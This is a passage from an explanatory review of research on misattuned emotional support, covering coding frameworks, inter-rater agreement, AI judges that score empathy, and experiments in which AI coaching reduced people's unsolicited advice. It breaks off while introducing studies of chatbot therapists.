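Sympathy made guests feel closer to the student and less lonely on the day, but neither effect lasted. It did not make them less upset, and straight after the conversation they were more upset than guests who received no sympathy, perhaps because they had gone back over the video without seeing it any differently. Guests who were given a new perspective were less upset on both days than those who weren't, and the difference was larger on the second day (an average of 5.70, against 7.08).

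Two days later, guests who had received sympathy also tended to think the conversation had done them more good (4.51 out of 7, against 3.96), though the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, people can feel helped by a conversation that hasn't made them less upset.

Nils and Rimé also describe an earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues, in which people watched an upsetting film and then talked to a supportive partner, talked to one who challenged their view of it, talked alone or didn't talk. Only those with the challenging partner recovered better than those who didn't talk. The paper's title, *It's not that bad*, would be a clear example of minimising if a friend opened with it.

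These results are evidence against the idea that validation is always enough, but they don't show that it is unnecessary. All the students who offered a new perspective, including the neutral ones, were also supposed to insist that the guest's feelings were normal and legitimate, so the experiment didn't test a new perspective without any validation.

The new perspective wasn't premature in the usual sense, either. The researchers chose the video, so they knew what would upset the guests and could prepare an answer. The students were also told to ask questions, including which part was most shocking. A friend who hears that someone's sister hung up starts with much less information. A video about other people's suffering is also a limited stand-in for a family quarrel, in which the person may feel guilty or have a decision to make.

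Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort may be suitable just after an upsetting event and a new perspective may be more useful later, because freshly upset people tend to resist changing their view. *Psychosocial consequences of sharing emotions* similarly describes people who share an emotion as not yet ready to reframe it. This order is plausible and resembles Feng's advice to offer comfort before solutions. But in the experiment, the new perspective helped within minutes of the video, and no group received comfort first and a new perspective on a later day.

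## Identifying misattunement in text: coders, recipients and AI judges

To measure how often supporters reassure too early or minimise a feeling, researchers write a question, such as how much unsolicited advice the supporter gave, and a scale for the answer. Several coders, people trained to apply written scoring rules, then score the same conversations separately. If their scores agree well enough, the researchers combine them. Many researchers now also use an AI judge, a language model that scores replies by similar rules.

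The result depends partly on how much text each score covers. Suppose the friend who told the woman in the car to get her CV out apologises in the next message and asks how she is. A coder who scores each message will record one misattuned reply and one good one. A coder who scores the whole conversation might give it 3 out of 5 for unsolicited advice, which wouldn't show that the friend had noticed the mistake and corrected it.

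### Four sets of questions

In their 2025 study of reliability, Kumar and colleagues compared four sets of questions, or frameworks. They developed one of these, Lend an Ear, themselves. Raters read a whole conversation and score, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), how far the supporter:

1. validated the other person's emotions
2. asked questions and encouraged the person to say more
3. paraphrased to show understanding
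4. gave unsolicited advice
5. shifted the focus to themselves
6. dismissed the other person's emotions.

High scores are good on the first three questions and bad on the rest. Unsolicited advice and minimising each have a question, but premature reassurance doesn't, so a coder who reads "You'll be fine!" must decide whether it dismisses the feeling. Kumar and colleagues' instructions to their AI judge suggest that reassurance can do this. In one of their examples, someone who has just lost a job at 52 is told that 52 is still young, with a note that this may feel minimising.

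The other three frameworks are older and mostly measure how much of something good a reply contains. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, introduced EPITOME for replies on online support forums. Coders give each reply 0, 1 or 2 for emotional reactions (warmth or concern), interpretations (understanding of the person's experience) and explorations (attempts to learn more). The examples below answer a post from someone about to have an anxiety attack:

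| | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

EPITOME gives premature reassurance a point. A supporter who describes their own anxiety attacks gets full marks for interpretation, although a Lend an Ear coder might say that the supporter had shifted the focus to themselves. "Try talking to friends" scores zero on all three measures, and so does an insult. This suited Sharma and colleagues, who wanted to find empathy and left abuse to other tools. But a researcher looking for misattuned replies can't assume that a low score means anything went wrong.

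The second older framework, Empathetic Dialogues, comes from Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. They paid 810 people to hold nearly 25,000 short conversations, which developers could use to train and test chatbots. In each conversation, one person described a time when they had felt a particular emotion, chosen from a list of 32, and the other replied without seeing the label. Raters judge a reply's empathy, relevance and fluency. They answer only one question about empathy, so a low score could mean that the reply was cold, dismissive or full of advice.

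For the last framework, Perceived Empathy, 501 people recorded an account of a complex personal situation, and either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat replied in writing. Raters answer nine questions about each reply on a seven-point scale. Six concern how much the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The other three cover emotional support, practical advice and the effort put into the reply. Raters score how much advice a reply contains, but not whether the person wanted it.

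The nine questions also overlap heavily, which limits how much information they give. Kumar and colleagues found that, for eight of the nine, the experts' answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation. For example, a reply that would make someone feel affirmed would nearly always make them feel accepted too.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on coders is how often they give the same score, but this can mislead when one score is very common. Sharma and colleagues trained a language model to apply EPITOME to replies from TalkLife, a peer support site. Its scores for interpretations matched the coders' scores 87.5% of the time, but the coders had given 78% of the replies a zero, so a program that always answered zero would have matched them about 78% of the time.

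Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the coders' actual disagreement with the disagreement you would expect if each had handed out the same scores at random. On a five-point scale, a gap of three points should matter more than a gap of one, so researchers often square the differences. The resulting measure, quadratically weighted kappa, is:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

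The observed disagreement is the average of (*a* − *b*)², where *a* and *b* are the two coders' scores for the same reply. The expected disagreement is the same average taken over every possible pairing of one coder's scores with the other's, including scores for different replies. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

Suppose two coders score ten replies for unsolicited advice and for dismissing emotions:

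| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, coder A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Advice, coder B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dismissing, coder A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing, coder B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

On both questions, they give eight replies the same score and differ by one point on the other two, so the observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. The advice scores are spread out, so the expected disagreement, which is the average squared difference over all 100 pairings, is 5, and kappa is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.96. The scores for dismissing are nearly all 1, so only 32 of the 100 pairings differ, each by one point. The expected disagreement is then 0.32, and kappa is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38.

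The coders agreed equally often on both questions, but a couple of small disagreements can lower kappa a great deal when a behaviour is rare or nearly every reply gets the same score. This happened in *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of chatbots that give long-term emotional support, where an AI judge and human raters scored dialogues from two versions of the model Mistral-24B. For one version, they gave the same score 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19, mainly because the human raters gave consistently high marks. For the other, they gave the same score only 70% of the time, but kappa was 0.57.

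Partly for this reason, Chi and colleagues had their raters record whether a behaviour occurred before scoring its strength from 1 to 4. This separates raters who missed a behaviour from raters who saw it but disagreed about its strength. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because kappa is low for dismissing in the example above even though raters chose between only two values. Reporting kappa together with exact agreement and the share of replies that showed the behaviour is safer.

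### Advice is easier to spot than minimising

Kumar and colleagues took 200 conversations, 50 from each of the four frameworks' datasets. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the study, answered the 21 questions. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, had already scored the conversations from the three older datasets, and Kumar and colleagues recruited 150 more crowdworkers for Lend an Ear. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges. Their main results, from 2025, use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

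The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the AI judge and the experts. For crowdworkers and experts, the preprint gives a median of 0.33 in one place and 0.20 in another. The figures for the 21 separate questions have a median of 0.33, so 0.33 is probably correct.

These are the results for the six Lend an Ear questions:

| Question | Between pairs of experts | AI judge and experts | Crowd and experts |
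|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 0.25 to 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Shifting focus to oneself | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Northwestern University's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), describes the AI models as almost as good as experts and much better than other people. That is fair for most of the questions, but on dismissing emotions the AI judge did little better than the crowd.

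The comparison also favours the AI judge in two ways. Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the median of the three experts' scores, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts directly with one another. They also gave the judge long instructions and three sample conversations with the experts' scores, whereas the experts had only a brief overview of each framework. They acknowledge that experts would probably agree more after the usual training. For example, coders trained in verbal person-centredness have reached 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement.

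The AI judge's score for advice is less certain than the table suggests. In a supplementary comparison of models and prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 for advice instead of 0.66, GPT-4o scored 0.51 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.29. On dismissing emotions, the three models scored between 0.11 and 0.14, and asking them to reason step by step made the results slightly worse. All three were better at identifying advice than dismissal, though perhaps not as good as experts.

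Coders can usually recognise advice from its wording, since phrases like "Have you tried...", "you should" and "why don't you" almost always introduce a suggestion. To code advice as unsolicited, they also have to check whether the person had asked for it. This may explain why the experts agreed more about practical advice in the Perceived Empathy conversations (0.69 to 0.81) than about unsolicited advice in Lend an Ear, though the conversations were different, so other explanations are possible.

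Minimising has fewer telltale words. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts thought this dismissed the person's emotions, because it treated a particular bad experience as something that happens to everyone. Four crowdworkers each interpreted it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding or dismissing emotions.

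The crowdworker who found "we all wish" validating had a point, since the phrase can show someone that they aren't alone. Whether it minimises the problem depends on what the person has just said and what the supporter does next. Here, the experts found no sign that the supporter had encouraged the person to say more or shown any understanding, which makes it more plausible that the phrase was minimising.

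In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers may have given supporters credit for meaning well.

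Some programs use context poorly even when they receive it. Sharma and colleagues' model took both the support seeker's post and the reply as input, but *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that models scoring empathy tend to ignore the post. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full conversation, so missing context can't explain its low kappa for dismissing emotions. Clear cases of dismissal may have been rare, which would lower kappa, but the experts' kappa was at least 0.35 on the same conversations.

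A later study, *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness in people and models. It applied four of the Lend an Ear questions to chatbots' replies to simulated users in distress, some of whom had delusions. Five trained annotators agreed least about dismissing emotions, with an alpha of 0.27, compared with 0.49 for unsolicited advice. Three AI judges, Qwen3-30B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the annotators at 0.17 to 0.29 on dismissing and 0.35 to 0.57 on advice. None of these was among the strongest models of 2026, so a more capable judge might do better, but it would still lack a reliable standard to match if trained people can't agree on what counts as dismissive.

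### Instructions for an AI judge

Aquilina and colleagues adapted their instructions from Kumar and colleagues' prompt. They ask the model to act as an expert in empathic communication and give it seven principles. One, "Listening vs. Fixing", concerns whether the reply "prioritises emotional acknowledgment before or instead of solution-offering". The model also receives three human conversations that trained raters have scored. It then answers a single question about one reply. Shortened and put in plainer words, the prompt for unsolicited advice goes roughly like this:

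> You are an expert in empathic communication. How far does this reply give advice the person did not ask for?
>
> Consider whether the supporter listens before trying to fix anything, reflects the feeling before suggesting a next step, and avoids telling the person what to do.
>
> Use these three scored conversations as a guide. Earlier messages are only for context. Rate the last reply as 1 (not at all), 2 (somewhat) or 3 (very), and finish with that number.

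"Listening vs. Fixing" guides the judge here but isn't scored separately. A judge following these instructions should give "Get your CV out tonight" a 3, because the woman hadn't asked what to do and her friend ignored how she felt.

The principles also reflect a view of good support. Kumar and colleagues tell their judge that the main goal with someone who is hurting is to make them feel "seen and heard", and that fixing the problem can wait. This suits the woman in the car, but a judge that applies it literally may penalise advice that someone had hinted at wanting, or a useful referral. Kumar and colleagues use "Have you reached out to a therapist?" as an example of fixing too soon, whereas Aquilina and colleagues have a separate safety score that rewards a chatbot for directing people to professional help. The same sentence could therefore improve a reply's safety score and count against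 it as unsolicited advice, though keeping the two scores separate at least makes the conflict visible.

More detailed guidelines can make an AI judge more reliable. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues had four models rate the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 text-based sessions. With detailed guidelines, the models' average correlation with human ratings rose by about 24%. GPT-4's correlation rose by 76% on the subtle question of whether the counsellor and client seemed to like each other. But even the best combination of model and instructions reached an overall correlation of only about 0.50.

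An AI judge's instructions don't always override its preferences. *HEART* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges and people chose the better of two replies in emotional support conversations. The judges' instructions defined attunement as following the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation rather than offering generic reassurance. The judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (79.5%). But when the judges disagreed with people, they tended to prefer warm replies with nothing specific in them, such as "That sounds really tough."

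The AI judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and pairs of them agreed 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. Adding more AI judges may therefore repeat the same mistake. Choosing between two replies doesn't show whether either was attuned. Some of the researchers behind the test work for Hippocratic AI, which sells AI for healthcare and has a commercial interest in such comparisons.

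Before relying on an AI judge, researchers can have people score a sample and check whether they agree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between AI and people closely follows agreement among people across text-coding tasks, while crowdworkers' agreement with other human coders stays lower. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that the AI judge tended to agree with the experts on questions where the experts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.67), while the crowd showed this pattern much less (0.17).

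That check is useful but not enough, because dismissing emotions was an exception to the pattern. Results from one study also don't necessarily carry over to another. Kumar and colleagues' experts often disagreed about interpretations in EPITOME, with kappas as low as 0.26, but in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, AI and people agreed more on interpretation than on the other three empathy categories. An AI judge therefore needs to be tested on each question, using the kind of conversation it will score.

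### How people rate replies from AI

Researchers have also used ratings of empathy to compare chatbots with people. *Large Language Models and Empathy* reviewed 12 studies from 2023. All of them tested ChatGPT-3.5, and half compared it with other models. In the best-known comparison from that year, John Ayers and colleagues collected doctors' answers to 195 questions on a Reddit forum and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Health professionals rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

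Quartz attributes ChatGPT's advantage to the length of its answers, which had a median of 211 words, compared with 52 for the doctors' answers. Length probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much. The more serious limits are that the raters judged single answers and had no personal stake in them. If a soothing answer missed the question, the rater didn't have to accept it or ask again.

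Later findings are mostly similar. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that estimated AI's advantage in short empathic replies at 0.55 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply would score higher than about 71% of human replies. Recipients have also tended to rate AI replies higher when they didn't know the source. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, most participants rated the AI replies more empathic than the human reply more often than they rated them less empathic. Human raters in *HEART* preferred the AI reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human reply in 35.8%, with the rest tied.

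In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton explains AI's high ratings by comparing an AI reply to the average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of a cow. Most guesses are some way off, but the errors cancel out. Because a language model draws on so much human writing, its replies similarly lose many of the oddities and mistakes of individual supporters. This would explain why chatbots seldom sound harsh. It may also explain why they sound generic, since an average reply will suit many people moderately well without closely suiting the person who receives it.

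Desmond Ong and colleagues use the term "AI penalty" for the drop in ratings when people learn that a reply came from AI. One explanation is that people value it when a human supporter gives up time and attention for them, which a chatbot doesn't do.

Shi and colleagues tested whether it also matters who people wanted to talk to. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience, good or bad, and said whether they would rather share it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them either another participant or an AI as a partner and told them which kind it was. Participants chatted with their partner by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Both kinds of partner were instructed to be supportive and empathic. In the final sample of 944 people, only those who had preferred an AI rated its support as better than a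 person's.

The choice partly reflected participants' expectations. Before the conversation, they thought on average that a person would be more supportive than an AI, but also more judgemental. Those who chose AI expected little difference in support and a larger one in judgement. Someone who fears being judged may therefore feel relieved to talk to a chatbot and rate its replies higher, even if they are no better attuned.

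Talking to an AI also made people more willing to choose one again, whether or not they had wanted it the first time. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 participants had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal.

These results make ratings harder to interpret when the rater knows the source, because the ratings also reflect what the rater thinks of chatbots and whether they wanted to talk to one. Hiding the source is a better way to test whether the words fit. But people using a chatbot know what it is, so blind ratings may not show how supported they will feel.

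### Trained coders or the people who were upset?

Trained coders and support seekers can disagree considerably about the same reply. Some people in the Perceived Empathy dataset had rated how understood, validated and cared for they felt, and Kumar and colleagues compared these ratings with those of crowdworkers and experts on six questions. Median agreement with the recipients (kappa) was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts.

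This doesn't necessarily mean crowdworkers are better at telling which replies people like. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and crowdworkers were generous too. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both groups may have wanted to be nice to the supporter. Quadratically weighted kappa is lower when one rater is stricter, even if both rank the replies in the same order. Suppose three recipients give scores of 5, 6 and 7, and an expert gives the same replies 3, 4 and 5. The rankings are identical, but kappa is only 0.25. The correlation between experts' and recipients' scores would help to show how much of their disagreement came from the experts' strictness.

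Still, there is a strong case for asking recipients, because coders cannot directly see what the support seeker feels and wants. Experts with the same training may also agree because they share a preference. Two of Kumar and colleagues' three experts were a senior professor and a junior scholar who had trained with that professor, so some of their agreement may reflect that training. If a coder marks a suggestion as unsolicited advice but the recipient says it was exactly what they needed, the coder has probably missed an indirect request.

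Trained coders can apply the same rules to hundreds of conversations and point to the words behind each score. They are less likely than recipients to reward a reply just for being pleasant, which matters because people easily miss it when a supporter endorses a one-sided story. Recipients may also rate a reply kindly out of politeness to a stranger who tried to help, or because they have no better reply to compare it with.

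Coders can reliably identify advice in a reply, but only the support seeker can say whether it was welcome. With minimising, even its presence in a reply is uncertain, so researchers have more reason to ask both coders and support seekers. They could combine the two kinds of rating by asking people what they want before they receive a reply, then having coders check the reply against the answer. Even an unsure answer would be more useful to coders than a guess, but none of the four frameworks includes such a question.

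## How often human supporters misattune, and whether coaching helps

In the Lend an Ear experiment, GPT-4o played one of five people seeking support. Kumar and colleagues had written what each person wanted into the script, so they didn't have to ask. One, Emily, is a 52-year-old HR manager who has just lost her job. Her friends tell her that she'll find something in no time, but according to the script she really needs someone to acknowledge how hard this is. Of the other four, one has missed a promotion, one feels overlooked at work, one has a mother with cancer and one has just lost their father.

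The supporters were 968 adults who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each held three text conversations, making 2,904 in all. A conversation lasted about four minutes and ran to roughly a dozen messages, half of them from the participant. Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- The control group went straight from one conversation to the next.
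- The video group watched two clips, each under a minute long, by an expert in empathic communication.
- The coached group received up to five sentences of feedback from GPT-4o on the conversation they had just finished, and could ask it questions.
- The combined group had both the videos and the coach.

The first conversation came before any training, so it served as a baseline. GPT-4o also scored every conversation on the six Lend an Ear questions. Adding the ratings for the three good qualities and subtracting those for the three bad ones gives an overall score between −12 and 12. Kumar and colleagues had found that AI judges were close to experts in reliability on most such questions, but not on the one about dismissing emotions.

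### Sorting the sentences

Before anyone chose categories, Kumar and colleagues used a program to find patterns in what participants wrote. An OpenAI model converted each of 29,520 sentences into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to compress each list and rebuild it. The network had 128 units but could use only two for any one sentence, so each unit had to specialise in something that many sentences shared. One responded to "I'm so sorry" and another to remarks about updating a CV. Finally, the researchers used a language model to describe the common theme of the sentences that activated each unit most strongly.

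This produced 128 themes for workplace troubles and another 128 for personal ones. Three of the researchers sorted the themes into four groups:

| Group | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy | 25% | Sympathy, validation, offers to be there |
| Cognitive empathy | 27% | Showing understanding, asking questions |
| Motivational empathy | 26% | Praise, encouragement, reassurance |
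| Misattuned | 22% | Advice, dismissing emotions, turning to oneself |

Participants wrote about ten sentences per conversation, so 22% means roughly two misattuned sentences in each, mostly advice. That figure includes conversations held after training, and untrained people probably do slightly worse. When Kumar and colleagues used a rougher method to sort a sample of first conversations, about 25% of the themes were misattuned, including 19% that were advice.

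The 22% also depends on how the sentences were grouped. "Everything will be okay" and "when one door closes, another opens" both count as motivational empathy. Either would be premature reassurance from someone who hasn't yet asked what is wrong, so the 22% leaves out much of it. But the misattuned group includes encouragement to take time to process one's emotions, which many people would find considerate. The program also sorted each sentence on its own, without checking whether the support seeker had asked for advice. The 22% therefore covers kinds of sentence that are often misattuned, though some of them may have been welcome.

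### Turning the conversation to oneself

Self-oriented replies were rare, at about 1% of the themes in first conversations. They made up 3.6% of themes in the lowest-scoring tenth and 0.1% in the highest-scoring tenth. They may have been rare partly because the supporters were strangers, who had little time for stories in four minutes and less history to draw on than friends would.

One participant's first conversation was with Rachel, whose mother has cancer. The participant opened with "my mom was diagnosed with cancer last year". Rachel said she was sorry and asked how the participant had coped, so she ended up comforting the person who was supposed to comfort her. The story later served as advice, when the participant described going home for a month and thinking it had been best for both of them.

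In a more successful example from the coach's instructions, a supporter tells someone who has lost a job about a similar experience, describes the anxiety it caused and then asks, "What was it like for you?" The sample feedback praises the question for inviting the other person to say more.

### Feeling empathic and sounding empathic

Participants' ratings of their general empathy and of their own replies both predicted their scores poorly. After the conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the AI judge rated 9% as having done so effectively. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%.

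A strict judge could explain this gap, but not why people's ratings of their own replies predicted at most 2.7% of the variation in scores. The true link could be somewhat stronger, because nearly everyone rated themselves highly, which left little variation to compare.

The main empathy questionnaire mostly measured how much participants feel what other people feel, for example whether their own leg hurts when a film character injures theirs. This tendency would not obviously help anyone find the right words for Emily, so the results don't show that caring about someone makes no difference.

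Studies with real recipients have found similar results. Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*, compared how 51 Brazilian doctors rated their own empathy with how 945 of their patients rated it. The total scores showed no reliable correlation, although with so few doctors the study could have missed a modest one. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* reports the same for 86 doctors in training and 566 patients. Each study found one weak correlation between a part of the doctors' questionnaire and one of the patients' scales, but neither correlation appeared in the other study, so both may be due to chance.

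Carrard, Bourquin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated-patient evaluations during formative interviews predict exam performance better than self-reported empathy*, found that among 867 medical students in Lausanne, those who rated themselves as more empathic did slightly better in later practical exams (standardised coefficients of 0.17 in the third year and 0.15 in the fifth). The link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how actors playing patients had rated the same students. The exams also tested history-taking and physical examination, so they only partly measure expressed empathy.

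People are also poor judges of how well they read others. According to *Measures of empathy and compassion*, self-ratings of this ability explained only about 1% of the variation in performance on behavioural tests across 85 studies with 14,327 participants. That figure comes from a meta-analysis, *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019), which concerns recognising feelings, a different skill from responding to them. The questionnaires and tests may also measure different things. Still, a supporter who wants to know how a reply came across would do better to ask the recipient.

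### What coaching changed

The control group's scores barely moved between the first conversation and the later two. The other groups improved on nearly every question. The table gives each group's change compared with the control group's, in standard deviations:

| Question | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Encouraging elaboration | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.56 |
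| Demonstrating understanding | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.58 |
| Unsolicited advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Shifting focus to oneself | +0.09 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |

The videos improved the overall score by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. These effects are large for training that fitted into a 20-minute session.

The videos reduced advice as much as the coach did, though neither video mentions advice. In the first, the expert explains that people comfort others badly because they have the wrong goal of cheering them up, and recommends letting them talk about how they feel. Perhaps people who stop trying to cheer someone up also stop trying to solve that person's problem. If so, a change of goal may be enough to reduce advice, and personal feedback may matter more for skills such as asking open questions, where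 the coach did much better than the videos.

The change looks smaller when measured in sentences. Compared with all participants' first conversations, coached participants' later conversations contained 5.1 percentage points less advice about workplace troubles and 3.8 points less about personal ones. Dismissive themes fell by 0.9 points for workplace troubles and 1.6 points for personal ones. Advice still made up 17.5% of what people wrote after coaching, according to the rougher sorting method.

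Rachel's supporter was among the participants who improved most. Two conversations later, the supporter asked a man whose father had died what he had most wanted his father to know and what his fondest memory was. But the supporter also told him that his father "wouldnt want you to feel sad", a kind of remark that Kumar and colleagues class as dismissing emotions.

GPT-4o played the support seeker, coached the participants and scored the results, and the coach taught the same six points that the judge scored. Scores were therefore likely to improve somewhat even if nobody had become more comforting. The result for dismissing emotions is the least secure, because AI judges are weakest on that question. Random errors would only make a difference between groups harder to detect, but if the judge scores warm-sounding replies as less dismissive, coached participants would seem to have improved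 more than they had.

Kumar and colleagues checked the scores with 150 new participants, who read pairs of conversations and chose the one that would make someone feel more heard. When the AI judge's overall scores differed by one point, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the difference was five points and 93% when it was ten.

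The coach raised scores by an average of 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to observers' choices gives a figure nearer 60%. The improvement is real, but observers would often miss it. The question was about feeling heard, so the test can't show whether the support seeker would have welcomed advice.

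### Practice without feedback

Another experiment separated the effect of feedback from that of practice. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, had 94 novice counsellors each talk to three AI patients. During the second conversation, which was the longest, half of the counsellors could read AI feedback on each of their replies. A program then compared the first and last conversations.

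The share of replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among those who only practised and rose by 5.4 points among those who also had feedback. The rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups was clear. The feedback group also asked better questions and reflected more of what the patient had said. Inappropriate suggestions fell by nearly the same amount in both groups (5.9 points with practice alone and 5.5 with feedback), so feedback doesn't seem to have caused the drop.

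Louie and colleagues attribute it to the patients, whose instructions made them sceptical of suggestions. The counsellors could see their advice failing and gave less of it. The patients didn't respond differently to empathic remarks, so counsellors without feedback had no reason to keep making them. This explanation is plausible but untested. Everyone seems to have met the patients in the same order, so the last patient may have invited fewer suggestions.

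The counsellors who only practised also became more confident in their listening and questioning, although these skills hadn't reliably improved and their empathy had declined. If Louie and colleagues are right about the patients, people who practise on a simulation learn whatever it rewards. GPT-4o's support seekers were told to want understanding, so they could reward validation but were poor practice for recognising when someone wants help with a decision.

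### AI supporters in the same conversations

In tests reported in 2026, Kumar and colleagues also had four language models play the supporter in 100 conversations each. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 11.58 out of 12, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 11.49 and GPT-5.1 averaged 11.27. GPT-4o, the model that had coached people to hold back their advice, averaged 8.57, mainly because it gave more advice and asked fewer questions than the other three.

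The models were told that the exercise was for practising empathic communication and that their replies should be concise and emotionally responsive. Their scores therefore show what they can do when asked, and a chatbot without such instructions may behave differently.

The high-scoring replies were also very alike. For each message, Kumar and colleagues measured the distance in meaning to the closest message from another conversation about the same trouble, with zero for identical messages. The distance averaged 0.18 to 0.20 for the models and about 0.44 for a random sample of people. The top-scoring tenth of human conversations averaged 0.35 to 0.38, so part of the similarity may come from scoring well. Coaching by itself did not make people's messages reliably more alike, and only 1.3% of coached conversations repeated one of the coach's suggested phrases in full.

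Someone who reads only one AI reply can't tell that other people are getting much the same one. But in a study described in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), participants still preferred to receive empathy from a person, even though they rated AI's empathic replies above those from people. Coaching human supporters is therefore worthwhile even if a model's replies would be rated higher.

### Is advice always a fault?

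Both the AI judge and the coach are instructed to treat fixing the problem as something that can wait. The coach is also instructed to discourage any advice given without permission. In the sample conversation about a lost job, the supporter suggests volunteering, and the support seeker calls this a good idea and explains how it might help. According to the sample feedback, the supporter should still have asked permission first.

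The same difficulty arises in Rachel's conversation. She said she was torn about leaving her job and life in New York to be with her mother, and that it was hard to know the right decision. The participant suggested taking a leave of absence first and finding out what her mother's plan was, and Rachel replied that it might be a good idea. Kumar and colleagues use this conversation to illustrate how the participant wrote before training, but Rachel had named a decision and the options, which is close to asking for advice.

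The case for teaching restraint is reasonable, since about a fifth of what people wrote was advice and most of the support seekers had just had bad news. But every support seeker in the experiment wanted to feel heard, so a participant who learned to read the other person would have scored the same as one who only learned to stop giving advice. An experiment could distinguish the two if some support seekers wanted comfort and others wanted a plan, without saying which at the start. All three conversations also took place in one sitting, and there was no later test of whether the habit lasted.

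## Advice before listening in chatbot replies

People often give advice before they have listened for long, and early tests found that language models did so even more. Later results vary widely. In one experiment, 99% of a model's replies contained advice, while in another, a different model never gave advice in place of comfort. Some of this difference is due to newer models, but much of it comes from what researchers chose to count.

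### Early comparisons with therapists

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 with a method called BOLT. They told each model to act as a professional therapist, using a prompt based on ones people shared on Reddit. The model either wrote a single reply within a real therapy transcript or held a whole conversation with a simulated client. A GPT-based classifier labelled what each reply did, using 13 categories such as problem-solving, reflecting an emotion and asking about an experience.

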